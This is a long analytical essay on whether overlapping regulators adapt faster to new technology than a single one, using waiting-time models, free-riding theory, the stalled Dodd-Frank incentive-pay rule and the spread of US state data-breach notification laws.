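# Does fragmented regulatory authority adapt faster to fast-moving technology?

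## The claim and how it can be tested

A central regulator writes rules that bind the whole market. Under fragmented authority, several regulators have power over the same activity. They may be agencies of one government, states beside a federal government, or separate countries. A company that lends money online across the United States, for example, deals with federal agencies and the authorities of the states where its borrowers live. The rules can conflict, and the company has to satisfy each regulator separately. Some writers nevertheless think fragmented authority has a large advantage when technology changes quickly, because many regulators respond sooner than one.

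The strongest version of the claim starts from the premise that nobody knows at the outset which rules suit a new technology. On this view, if several regulators have power over it, any of them can act without waiting for the rest, so the first rule comes early. They will also try different rules at the same time, and so find a workable one sooner than a single body trying them in turn. If one regulator gets it wrong or does nothing, the others can still act.

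The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for work on how communities manage common resources, made this argument about climate policy in *Green from the Grassroots* (2012). Since no one could know what would work, she wrote, the world needed a system that could "evolve and adapt rapidly", and overlapping policies in cities, states and nations would serve better than one binding treaty. She argued that cities could copy each other, as when Beijing rapidly adopted pollution controls, which had taken Los Angeles decades to bring in. Ostrom conceded that the approach had not yet slowed the rise in global emissions.

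American writers on AI have since taken up the argument. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, goes furthest in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. He argues that even a much more effective Congress could not do the job alone, because AI is "too big and too fast-moving for one governing body" and "parallel beats serial". Kohler's *Technology Federalism* (2025) called the states "regulators of first resort" where Congress is slow, and counted at least nineteen that had passed comprehensive privacy laws since 2018. J.B. Branch argues in a Gulf Today op-ed, *AI needs rules and states can't be forced to wait* (2026), that states respond faster because they are closer to the public. A former regulator made a similar case for cryptocurrency in CoinDesk (2021), arguing that many federal and state regulators leave room for experiment, whereas a single one would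 be "judge, jury and executioner". The theoretical paper *From Firms to Computation* (2025) makes the claim about discovery almost in its pure form, that overlapping jurisdictions shorten the search for rules that work locally. It leaves the metrics for comparing such systems to future work.

Few of these people want many regulators with no central authority. Weinberg would have Congress set minimum federal rules on dangers such as threats to national security and let states adopt stricter ones. Lawyers call this floor preemption, because federal law preempts, or displaces, only weaker state laws. The legal scholar Hung (2026) likewise defends local responsiveness within a "cooperative federalism".

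One weakness in their evidence is that most of it concerns Congress. Weinberg points out that Congress has not passed a general privacy law since the internet began. This is good evidence that Congress is slow, but much weaker evidence about central regulators, because a legislature that never acts never creates one. A fair comparison would be between several regulators and a single body that already has the power and duty to act.

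### The pacing problem and Thierer's answer to it

The debate arises from the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology outpacing "the speed of governance and regulation". He had argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that the law may even be slowing down, with legislatures in gridlock and agencies slow to change their rules. As a result, some activities fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful oversight.

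Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, built on this work in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022). He argued that Congress has largely stopped making technology policy, that the agencies are overwhelmed, and that "soft law and decentralized governance" are the second-best option. Readers could easily mistake the essay for a defence of having many regulators. Soft law means norms without direct legal force. It includes guidance documents, voluntary technical standards, industry codes, private certification, and "sandboxes" in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision. The essay's main example is driverless cars. Congress failed session after session to pass a framework, so the Department of Transportation issued guidance in September 2016, a revised version a year later and a third in October 2018.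 The department produced the three versions quickly, within 25 months, but they only recommended practices and were not binding.

Thierer's decentralized governance therefore mostly spreads work from government to companies, standards bodies and informal forums. This differs from dividing binding powers among several regulators, and the essay treats patchworks of binding policy as a drawback. Thierer does see some value in local experiments, chiefly state sandboxes, and accepts that hard law may be necessary for grave risks, including catastrophic or irreversible ones.

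Thierer's later work clearly does not support the claim that many regulators adapt faster. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), submitted to a House of Representatives subcommittee in September 2025, Thierer asked Congress to preempt state rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the handful of companies that build them. Thierer argued that states lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to regulate frontier AI, and that their rules affect people in other states. States would keep their general consumer-protection and discrimination laws, along with control of matters such as policing and schools. They could also run sandboxes, so the state experiments Thierer welcomes mostly involve relaxing rules. Thierer still held this position in March 2026, when the podcast DC EKG's *State AI Laws, Preemption and Health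 Innovation with Adam Thierer* (2026) presented the case that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation.

### The case that fragmentation causes delay

Other writers instead count fragmentation among the causes of the pacing problem. Davis, Signé and Esposito (2022) observed in *Interoperable, agile, and balanced*, a Brookings Institution working paper, that digital technology touches almost every part of government, so a privacy measure affects national security, telecommunications and transport. Departments specialise and keep to themselves, and unless they coordinate, the overlaps can "undermine, slow, or halt technology policy efforts altogether". States, provinces and powerful cities add more parties to the negotiation, and dealing with each one takes time, staff attention and expertise.

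This mechanism is plausible, but the paper's figures measure costs to firms, not how quickly regulation adapts. Davis and colleagues cite an estimate that differences between national rules cost financial institutions five to ten percent of annual revenue, at least $780 billion a year, but rules that are expensive for firms can still be adopted early. Their historical examples don't show that concentrated power acts quickly either. Britain took more than fifty years after people formally raised the issue of child labour to pass an enforceable limit on children's hours, even though Parliament didn't have to wait for state legislatures.

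### Three kinds of fragmentation

Much of the disagreement comes from lumping together arrangements that work differently.

Several agencies of one government can share a field. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, said in PYMNTS's *Regulators Look to New Tools, Tactics to Keep Pace with Innovation* that the United States has hundreds of regulatory agencies and that many of them might deal with a single financial technology. A federal agency's rule normally binds the whole country, so the first rule may protect every customer from the day it takes effect. These cases test whether overlapping mandates mean that at least one agency already has the power to regulate a new product when it arrives. The opposite result is a regulatory gap, an activity that no regulator has both the power and the duty to supervise.

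Fragmentation between states and a federal government needs a different test, because a state's rule generally protects only its own residents. The test is whether some states act while the federal government stalls, and then whether other states or the federal government follow. The federal government can also end this process early by preempting state laws, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically displace state technology laws without supplying a federal replacement.

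Branch argues that large technology companies build to the strictest major state standard, often California's, and apply it nationwide. Thierer describes the same behaviour but draws the opposite lesson, that the ideal of the states as laboratories fails when one or two big states in effect choose the rule for everyone. If companies do behave this way, protection spreads quickly but the other states lose much of their value as separate experiments, so an advocate of the state version of the claim cannot count the full benefit of both. Customers in those other states also have no legal right to the protection, and the company can withdraw it.

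National regulators in different countries usually have no common government above them (the European Union is the large exception). Each is a central regulator at home, so comparing countries tests whether some regulators act sooner and whether the rest learn from them, as Ostrom's cities did. It tests rivalry inside a single market only where firms sell across borders. Such firms can pull out of a country, as the *Los Angeles Times* did for months when Europe's data-protection law took effect. They can also choose a location or licence that puts them under the lighter regime, which is known as regulatory arbitrage.

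### Three times

Davis and colleagues cite car safety as an example of slow government because about half a century passed between the mass adoption of the car and the 1966 legislation that let the federal government set vehicle standards. Branch lists car safety among the fields where states moved first. Both can be right, since Branch is describing the earliest rules and Davis and colleagues a national one. A test of the claim therefore needs to distinguish at least three meanings of "fast", including the time to the first rule and the time to a national rule.

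*Time to first action* runs from a product's general sale, or its first documented harm, to the first binding rule or enforcement step by any regulator. *Time to full coverage* runs from the same starting point until a binding rule protects every customer in the market. *Time to revision* runs from evidence that a rule is wrong or outdated to the rule's replacement.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a home air cleaner that gives off a harmful gas goes on sale on the same day in two countries of equal size. One country has a single regulator, which sets a limit after four years. The other has ten states with equal populations. The quickest state sets a limit after one year, and the rest follow after two, two, three, three, four, six, seven, eight and nine years. In year five, scientists show that the limit both countries have been using is too lax. The six states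 that have already adopted it replace it within one to three years, and the other four adopt the better limit from the start. The single regulator takes seven years to change its rule.

| Measure | Ten states | One regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | 1 year | 4 years |
| Time to full coverage | 9 years | 4 years |
| Time to revision | 1 to 3 years | 7 years |

The ten states rank ahead of the single regulator on two of the three measures but behind it on the third, the average customer's wait for a rule. Even though one state acts very early, that wait is 4.5 years under the states and 4 years under the single regulator. These numbers are invented, and others could give a different ranking. Counting from the first documented harm instead of the first sale would change the waits but not their order, as long as both countries use the same date.

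### Why faster may not be better

None of these times measures whether a rule is any good. Regulators often have a good reason to wait, which the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* describes as the "information problem". Early on, they cannot tell whether an invention will spread or fade, and a premature rule may be badly framed. An early mistake does much less harm if the regulator corrects it soon than if it stays in force for decades, so time to revision matters as much as the other two.

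Central governments have a poor record of updating their rules. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte analysis, which found that 68 percent of federal regulations had never changed since they were issued and another 17 percent had changed only once. Some of those rules may still be sound, and the figures include no comparison with the states. According to a Lawfare article critical of state AI bills, state laws without an expiry date also tend to stay on the books, and real experiments need a testable hypothesis, data and preferably replication. Legislators seldom provide these. States can pass fifty different laws and learn very little if nobody compares the results, and Davis and colleagues found that jurisdictions share too little evidence about what works.

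### What case evidence can show

Little research addresses the general question. In *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, Baldwin et al. (2023) identified critical gaps in the study of systems with many centres of authority and proposed a framework for tracking how they change over the long term. That leaves case histories, which have three limits.

The available cases cover only a handful of technologies, most of them in rich countries. That is too few to separate the effect of dividing authority from the effects of the technology, the politics of the decade or a single energetic legislator.

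We also cannot observe how the past twenty years would have gone with a national privacy agency in place of the state laws. Comparing states helps somewhat, but the states that act early are not a random sample. California, for example, is larger, richer and home to more of the companies concerned. A state law may also push Congress to act or relieve the pressure on it, so the timing of federal action is not independent of the timing of state action.

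The last limit is selection bias, which probably weakens the claim most. People remember the cases in which a regulator acted early. When many regulators had the power to act and none did, there is no pioneering statute to write about and often no date to record. Studying only the cases of early action will almost inevitably make fragmented authority look fast, so a fair test has to include the markets where every regulator waited.

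## Why many regulators might act sooner, or later, than one

If enough regulators are free to act, at least one will usually issue a rule early just by chance. A simple model shows why, and why that early rule is a poor guide to how long most customers wait.

Suppose a new product goes on sale on the same day throughout a country of n states with equal populations. Each state has its own regulator, which acts independently of the others and takes T years on average to act. A regulator that has not yet acted is as likely to act next month as it was in any earlier month, so its waiting time is exponentially distributed. Real legislatures don't behave like this, since they meet in sessions and respond to scandals, but the assumption simplifies the arithmetic.

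Suppose there are n = 50 regulators and each takes T = 5 years on average to act. Each then acts at a rate of one fifth per year, so together they produce ten rules a year at first. The first rule therefore arrives after T/n on average, which is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The next takes another 5/49 of a year, because 49 regulators are left. The gaps grow as fewer regulators remain. When only two are left, the next rule takes two and a half years on average, and the last takes another five. Adding up the gaps gives an average of T(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) for the last rule, or 22.5 years. The last five regulators account for about half of that.

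The average customer waits five years regardless of the number of states, because each customer depends on one regulator, which takes five years on average. Dividing the country into more states makes the first rule come sooner and the last rule come later.

| Who regulates | First rule | Average customer's wait | Last rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states, averaging 5 years each | 2.5 years | 5 years | 7.5 years |
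| 10 states, averaging 5 years each | 0.5 years | 5 years | 14.6 years |
| 50 states, averaging 5 years each | 0.1 years | 5 years | 22.5 years |
| 1 central regulator that needs 3 years | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |

The central regulator takes thirty times as long to issue a rule as the first of the fifty states to act, but it protects the average customer two years sooner than the states do. When it acts, only about 45 percent of the states have rules. It would have to act within five weeks to match the first state, but it only has to be as quick as a typical state to match the average customer's wait under state rules.

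Also, when there are many regulators, the first can act early even if most are slow. If each of the fifty took fifty years on average, the first would still act after one year and would seem quick compared with the central regulator. An early law in one state is therefore weak evidence that states generally act quickly.

The five-week figure also holds only if regulators already have something to act on. If evidence of harm takes two years to emerge, the first rule arrives after about 2.1 years. A hundred more regulators would hardly change that, because they would shorten only the part of the delay that varies from one regulator to another.

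### Copying and free riding

Regulators do watch each other, and Ostrom's hopes for cities and climate policy depended on it. Suppose the first state's rule makes drafting easier, so every other state then takes two and a half years on average instead of five. The average customer waits just over two and a half years, less than under the central regulator, but the last state still takes more than eleven years. The other states would have to average less than eight months each for all fifty to finish within three years.

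The arithmetic also leaves out the limits of copying. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) builds on earlier research showing that successful policies spread mainly between similar states, so the states least like the pioneer may be the slowest to follow. States that copy a rule without checking it also copy its mistakes.

A bigger difficulty is that a state which expects to copy others has a reason to let them go first, which economists call free riding. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, showed how free riding weakens the incentive for politicians who want re-election to try new policies. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, compared voting under central and decentralised government and found that the temptation to free ride grows with the number of governments. In their model, a central government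 usually experiments more than is best for society, while decentralised governments experiment too little.

Free riding can reverse the result that more regulators produce an earlier first rule. Suppose that having no rule does each state the same harm every year, that developing a workable rule costs as much as four years of that harm, and that other states can then copy the rule for free. A state on its own would develop the rule at once, since the harm would otherwise continue indefinitely. With several states, each weighs the harm of waiting another month against the chance that another state will act in that month and spare it the expense. If all the states behave alike, each is indifferent between waiting and acting when its rivals together act at a rate of once every four years. With two states, each must act at that rate, so the first rule arrives after two years on average. With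 fifty states, each state's 49 rivals share that rate, so the first rule takes 3.9 years on average.

The same game has a better outcome if everyone expects one particular state to go first. That state then gains nothing by waiting, so it acts immediately and the rest copy it. An obvious leader, such as a very large state with a lot at stake, may therefore matter more than the number of regulators.

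Callander and Harstad model both whether states experiment and which policies they try. Each of two districts chooses a policy, decides whether to pay for an experiment that might improve it, sees both results, and then adopts either its own policy or its neighbour's. Suppose an experiment succeeds half the time, costs 0.3, and is worth 1 to any district that uses a successful result. A district with no neighbour would experiment, because its expected gain is 0.5. If an identical neighbour is already experimenting, a district's own experiment helps it only when that experiment succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. Its expected gain is then 0.25, less than the cost, so it doesn't experiment. But a success would help both districts, so the second experiment is worth 0.5 to them jointly, which is more than it costs.

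Free riding weakens as the districts' preferences diverge, because a neighbour's policy then fits less well. Callander and Harstad found that districts therefore choose policies their neighbours will dislike, even when this makes the policies somewhat worse for themselves, so that the neighbours have to run their own experiments. Variety among state laws may thus come partly from states making their laws hard to borrow, which is the opposite of what advocates of policy laboratories want.

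Callander and Harstad propose a remedy in which a central government later imposes one of the tested policies on every district. Districts then compete to have their own policy chosen, which can make them experiment more and pick policies with wider appeal. By this reasoning, the prospect of a federal rule could encourage states to act if the federal government will choose from what they have tried. A state that expects Congress simply to cancel its law has little reason to write one. The stages in the model have no set length, so it bears on whether districts experiment and what they try, but only indirectly on how soon they act.

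Other theorists are more favourable to decentralisation. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, showed that free riding can promote local experiments when there are many policies to try, because a local government learns more by testing something new than by repeating its neighbour's test. In that model, a central government can consider only one experiment at a time. Callander and Harstad also cite a computer simulation by Kollman, Miller and Page in which many searchers working in parallel did better than a central search on problems of moderate complexity. Weinberg's claim that "parallel beats serial" is therefore right under some conditions, chiefly that the regulators try different things and that somebody adopts the best one.

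### How firms change the result

So far, each rule has protected only customers in the state that made it. Firms can choose to widen or narrow that protection.

If firms apply a large state's rule nationwide, as Branch says they do with California's, the wait for nationwide benefits depends on the number of such states, not on all fifty. If a rule in any of five large states is enough, customers everywhere benefit after T/5, or one year on average. If only California's rule is applied nationwide, they wait five years on average, as they would for any other single state, unless California is quicker than most. In either case, the last binding rule still arrives after 22.5 years on average.

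Mobile firms have the opposite effect. If a firm can serve the whole country from any state, it can settle in one that has no rule, as some American lenders have done to escape interest limits. Customers everywhere, including those in states that legislated early, are then unprotected until the last state acts, and their average wait rises from 5 years to 22.5. If only a tenth of customers buy from such firms, the average wait still rises to about 6.8 years. A state that gains jobs or fees from these firms also has a reason never to act, in which case full coverage never comes.

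A state's rule can avoid this problem if it covers any firm that sells to the state's residents, wherever the firm is based. Much of the disagreement over whether states can regulate technology is therefore about whether the law of the customer's state or the firm's state applies.

### Overlap as insurance

Legal and political scholars have defended overlapping authority on other grounds, mainly reliability. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument in a 1969 article on duplication in government. He described a pilot who landed safely despite a rudder problem because the airliner's many redundant parts let him use other features of the aircraft. Landau thought this redundancy made the airliner adaptable as well as reliable. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a blog post on defence spending, quotes his point that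 nobody could detect an error in an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts".

The spare parts in Landau's airliner all serve the same aircraft, but a law in Ohio does not protect a customer in Texas, so the fifty states do not back each other up in the same way. A state and a federal agency with power over the same customer come much closer. Suppose the state regulator takes five years on average to act, the federal one takes three, and neither affects the other. The customer is protected as soon as either acts, which takes just under two years on average, and never waits longer than it would take to get the federal rule alone. In the model, this arrangement beats the central regulator alone on time to first action, average wait and (very slightly) time to full coverage. Preempting state law before the federal agency has acted would remove that advantage.

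Adelman and Engel made a similar case for environmental law in *Adaptive Federalism* (2008). They wanted the legal system to keep a variety of rules in force and to keep a process for weeding out the worse ones. They therefore argued that courts should presume that federal law does not displace state law, and that federal rules should seldom stop states from setting stricter standards. They rejected the dominant economic theory, which assigns each problem to the level of government that matches its geographical size, so that cities would handle contaminated sites and nations or treaties would handle the climate. They objected that this theory is designed to find the best arrangement at one moment, although environmental problems are complex and keep changing.

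However, where the federal government sets a uniform standard, they would allow only a few competing state standards beside it, not fifty. This would keep some of the benefit of experiment while sparing firms most of the variety. The limit also implies that weeding out standards is hard when there are too many to compare. Wiseman and Owen (2018) warned against promoting state experiments by weakening the federal government, because states often rely on federal expertise, money and federally owned sites for those experiments. In the model's terms, cutting federal support could raise T for every state at once.

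### The regulatory commons

Unlike a backup system in an aircraft, a regulator can decide not to take over, and may reasonably hope that another one will. The legal scholar William Buzbee developed this objection in 2003 under the name "regulatory commons". When several governments or agencies could deal with a problem and none clearly must, each has little incentive to work on it. Voters are unlikely to blame any one of them for the harm. An official who does act may get little credit, cannot control the other regulators, and may find that their decisions make the new rule ineffective. Doing nothing is therefore the safe choice for each regulator, and the problem can persist even if all of them would like someone to solve it.

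The problem Buzbee describes differs from free riding on experiments. A state that free rides wants to avoid the work of finding a good rule, and will copy one once it exists. In Buzbee's account, a good rule may already be available, but officials still have little to gain from adopting it.

In the model, more regulators bring an earlier first rule only if dividing the blame or budget slows each one by a factor smaller than the number of regulators. Suppose a single regulator that bears all the blame acts after three years on average, while each of fifty regulators sharing the blame moves fifty times more slowly and takes 150 years. The first of the fifty acts after 150/50 = 3 years on average, the same as the single regulator, but the average customer waits 150 years. The same holds if dividing a fixed budget among fifty offices makes each one fifty times slower.

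In practice the slowdown is probably much smaller than that for states with their own budgets, elected legislators and residents who complain. It may be severe for agencies of one government whose mandates only marginally cover a new product. Landau's and Buzbee's reasoning alone cannot settle this. The two mechanisms can also operate in the same market, with agencies competing for the activities that bring credit and neglecting the thankless ones.

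### When every agency must agree

Overlapping regulators can act separately, but legislatures sometimes tell several agencies to write one rule together. The rule must then wait for the slowest agency. If six agencies each take five years on average to agree, the rule will take 5(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/6), or about 12 years, on average. This assumes that no agency changes its mind. If each one favours the rule 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six favour it at the same moment only about 12 percent of the time.

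American financial regulators have faced a case of this kind since 2010, when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. Section 956 of the act deals with bonuses and other incentive pay that encourage inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. According to *Bank Regulation* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the law gave six agencies until April 21, 2011 to issue joint regulations or guidelines. The six are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the National Credit Union Administration, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

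All six agencies published a proposal a week before the deadline, and Davis Polk (2024), a law firm, counted more than 10,000 comments on it. Five years later they replaced it with a different version, set out in the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016), but never made that final either. In 2024 three of them proposed the 2016 text again, as the FDIC's *Agencies Issue Proposal on Incentive-Based Compensation* announced, and the credit union regulator followed. The Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join. Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, said the proposal would not advance unless all six joined, ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported.

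The FDIC then withdrew its support for the effort in March 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025), and by September the SEC had moved the rule to its long-term agenda, according to The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025). In December 2025 the SEC told GAO that it could not implement the section alone and that it considered its own part done. Two months later the housing finance agency said it was ready to resume work when the others were willing. Staff at the Comptroller's office were still consulting the other agencies, and the remaining three had nothing new to report when GAO asked in February and March 2026. All six agencies had agreed with GAO's recommendation to finish the rule as soon as practicable, but almost fifteen years after the deadline, none had done so.

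This is a coordination failure, in which each regulator waits for the others although all of them say they want a common rule. The need for joint consent only partly explains the delay. GAO found that some leaders wanted broad principles while others wanted specific, strict requirements, and a single agency's board could have had the same disagreement. Lateness was also normal under Dodd-Frank. Gersen observed in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (2013) that the act contained more deadlines than Congress had set in all of the 1990s and that agencies had missed the overwhelming majority of them.

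The consent requirement does explain why four willing agencies could not make a rule in 2024. If each agency could have made a rule for the institutions it supervises, some of the banks and credit unions might have had one soon afterwards. Congress used a less demanding method elsewhere in the same act. As Gersen described, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee made up mostly of the heads of financial regulators, can place a large non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary. With six agencies, a two-thirds rule would need four votes. In the model, the fourth agency takes about 4.8 years on average to agree, compared with 12 for the sixth.

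It is unclear how much harm the missing rule has done. GAO took up the subject after three banks failed in early 2023, including one that paid bonuses on the day it collapsed. But executives at the failed banks had pay packages much like those at comparable banks. The median share of incentive pay was 86 percent at the failed banks and 83 percent at the others. Even without the rule, supervisors examined executive pay between 2017 and 2022 at 15 of the 21 large banks that GAO reviewed, and raised ten concerns at eight institutions. One of these institutions was the parent company of a bank that failed while the company was still correcting the problem.

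### What overlapping agencies cost firms

The best statistical evidence on overlapping federal agencies is about what they cost firms. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, analysed the full text of the Federal Register, the American government's daily journal of rules, proposals and notices, from 1994 to 2019. A program sorted the text into 100 topics by finding words that often appear together. For each topic and year, they calculated each agency's share of the words and subtracted the sum of the squared shares from one. A topic covered by a single agency scores 0, and one split evenly between two agencies scores 0.5. If the SEC writes 100 words on a topic and the Federal Reserve writes 1,900, their shares are 5 and 95 percent and the score is about 0.1.

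Kalmenovitz and colleagues scored each firm by weighting the topics by how much of its annual report dealt with them. This gave 60,573 observations, each covering one company in one year. Financial companies scored high. They deal with fairly few topics, but many agencies regulate each topic. Aviation safety inspection was one of the topics least divided among agencies.

Firms with higher fragmentation scores had higher overhead costs, lower productivity, lower profits and slower growth. Fewer new companies entered their industries, and small companies were more likely to leave. The researchers compared each firm with itself over time and with other firms in its industry in the same year. This removes many rival explanations, though regulators were not assigned to firms at random. The effects are modest. In a 2022 draft by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, a rise in fragmentation of one standard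 deviation, a measure of the typical spread between firms, went with a rise in overhead of about 4 percent of a standard deviation and a fall in productivity of about 3 percent of one. The number of competitors leaving a firm's industry rose by 8.6 percent.

Conflicting requirements hurt firms more than duplicate ones. The researchers tested this by looking at topics on which agencies mostly wrote their documents together, since co-authors are unlikely to contradict each other. For firms that mainly dealt with such topics, the effect on overhead was about a fifth smaller. This suggests that agencies should write more rules jointly, but the pay rule shows the danger of making this compulsory, because agencies that must all agree may produce no rule at all.

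The researchers also found that firms facing more fragmentation spent less on lobbying, probably because they could not tell which agency to lobby. If lobbying tends to delay rules, this would favour overlap, but lobbyists also inform regulators about new products. The researchers found in federal personnel records that promotions rise with an agency's activity, especially when the agency expands into topics outside its core expertise. This gives officials a reason to claim new territory, which is some evidence against Buzbee's expectation that they will leave it to other agencies.

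Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured the burden on firms, not speed, so their figures cannot show whether divided agencies reach a new product sooner than a single agency would. Their word counts show which agencies are active on a topic in a given year, but not when the product went on sale or first did harm. The data also leave out state regulators. If every agency ignored a new product, the Federal Register would contain no words about it to count.

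## Personal data on the internet: state breach laws and the broadband gap

In April 2002 hackers broke into the computer system that paid California's state employees. The state waited more than two weeks before telling them, as Savin recounted in *Report security breaches* (2003). No American law then gave people a general right to be told that someone had stolen their data, but California passed one five months later. From July 1, 2003, the California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002) required state agencies and firms doing business in California to tell residents when an unauthorised person had probably acquired their unencrypted personal information.

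Luck played a large part in the bill's passage. Joe Simitian, one of its sponsors, credited "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures" and several other accidents. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti quote the remark in a draft of *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011). With fifty legislatures, such accidents in any one of them can produce an early law.

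No other state's law took effect for the next year and a half. In October 2004, ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal records to insurers, other businesses and government agencies, noticed that criminals posing as small businesses had been buying its data. The company said an investigator asked it to keep quiet until January (Insurance Journal, 2005). It then wrote to about 35,000 Californians. *ChoicePoint*, a post by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, noted that the company at first refused to notify anyone outside California, since no law required it to. The attorneys general of nineteen states pressed it to do so, according to Internet News' *ChoicePoint Data Theft Fallout Spreads to 145,000*. ChoicePoint gave in and mailed more than 145,000 notices across the country, using California's law as its guide (Claims Journal, 2007).

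Schneier thought the public would never have heard of the theft without that law. If so, California's law protected its own residents early and also produced the evidence of harm that legislators elsewhere had lacked. They reacted quickly. New laws took effect in eight states in 2005 and nineteen in 2006, and Romanosky and colleagues counted 45 states with such laws by the end of 2009.

The last five states took much longer. Mississippi's law took effect in 2011, Kentucky's in 2014 and New Mexico's in 2017. South Dakota and Alabama signed theirs a week apart in March 2018, as Balch & Bingham's *Alabama Rounds Out the Roster with New State Data Breach Notification Law* (2018) recorded. South Dakota's took effect last, on July 1. Only about one American in twenty lived in these five states.

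Counting each state once, the average wait after the payroll break-in was about 5.6 years. If fifty states with that average had acted independently, as in the simple model, the first would have taken about six weeks and the last about 25 years. In fact, the first took 15 months and the last a little over 16 years. Copying would shorten the longest waits, and states did copy each other. Alabama apparently drew provisions from many other states' laws, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Alabama Becomes the Final State to Enact a Data Breach Notification Law* (2018).

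Most of the delay came before anyone filed the bill that passed. In the 41 states for which Romanosky and colleagues found dates, a successful bill took about ten months on average from filing to taking effect, not counting earlier bills that failed.

States with more identity theft did not act sooner either. Arizona's law took effect in 2007, two years after North Dakota's, although Arizona had one of the highest rates of reported theft and North Dakota one of the lowest. This counts against Branch's argument that states are quick because they are close to the public. The states seem to have reacted to a national scandal and to each other.

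### How firms coped with fifty laws

The customer's state of residence determines which breach law applies, so a firm gains nothing by moving to a state with a weak one. But a company with customers in every state has to comply with all fifty laws.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) describes how much the state laws differ. Some require notice whenever an outsider has acquired the data, others only if harm seems likely. Many only prohibit unreasonable delay, while others set a deadline, often 45, 60 or 90 days. Vermont gives firms 45 days to notify customers but 14 days to notify its attorney general. Minnesota requires firms to notify credit reporting agencies within two days.

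A firm can meet most, but not all, of these requirements by following the strictest state. Since 2016 California has required notices to explain what happened and how. Massachusetts forbids firms to tell customers how the breach occurred or how many people it affected, so no single letter can satisfy both states.

ChoicePoint's choice about whether to notify at all may have become common. Kesari suggests that companies operating in several states fit their national practice to the early laws, so later laws change little. The laws also affected what firms did before a breach. In a study excerpted in Schneier (2007), *Security-Breach Notification Laws*, security chiefs told Berkeley researchers that the duty to notify had empowered them to bring in access controls, audits and encryption.

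The one breach that researchers have examined store by store gives little support to the usual explanation, fear of losing customers. In 2014 Home Depot disclosed the theft of 56 million card numbers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) followed debit card sales at 302 Home Depot stores for 20 weeks, comparing stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the company's main rival, with the rest. Sales fell no further at the stores near a Lowe's, where customers could easily have switched. The study covers one retailer for a few months, so it cannot rule out an effect on firms whose customers trust them with more than a card number.

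### Did the laws reduce identity theft?

Because the states acted in different years, researchers could compare them. Romanosky and colleagues used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. Their data covered all fifty states over sixteen half-year periods from 2002 to 2009, 800 observations in all. Their model compared the change in complaints after a state's law took effect with the change over the same period in states without one. It controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide swings, income, unemployment, population, other fraud complaints and related credit laws.

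Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated that state breach disclosure laws cut identity theft by 6.1 percent on average. A draft of their paper gave 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8, so the data were consistent with anything from a very small reduction to a substantial one.

The estimate is also less robust than the interval suggests. Romanosky recalled in a blog post, Data Breach Investigation's *Evaluating Data Breach Disclosure Laws* (2011), that an earlier version with data up to 2006 had found no significant effect. In the draft, the effect falls to about 4 percent and is only marginally significant when the outcome is complaints per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of the number of complaints.

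Another difficulty is that the paper describes a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the complaints it counts cover identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets. Company breaches caused at most about 35 percent of known cases, so breach-related theft would have had to fall by about a sixth or more for total complaints to fall by 6 percent. It seems unlikely that notification letters alone had that much effect, since fewer than one in ten of the people ChoicePoint notified took up its free credit monitoring. Better security at firms would have to account for much of the rest of the fall.

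The study could also understate the effect if a few early laws led firms to notify customers nationwide, because people in the comparison states would then have benefited too. To check for this, Romanosky and colleagues tested whether a law had less effect once many other states had one, and found no significant difference.

Later studies disagree about the laws' effects. Kesari extended the data to 2020 and compared each state with a weighted average of other states whose earlier complaints had followed the same trend. The basic duty to notify reduced complaints by about 5.6 percent, close to the earlier estimate. Complaints fell 9.6 percent where firms also had to tell a state regulator and 9.3 percent where they faced a fixed deadline, but rose 4.9 percent where they had to report even low-risk breaches. Sullivan and Maniff, using data up to 2015 and a different method, had found that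 deadlines increased identity theft. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data. They suspected that inconsistent state standards were partly to blame and suggested a federal regime. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* used a similar comparison of states and found fewer breaches at firms once the laws applied.

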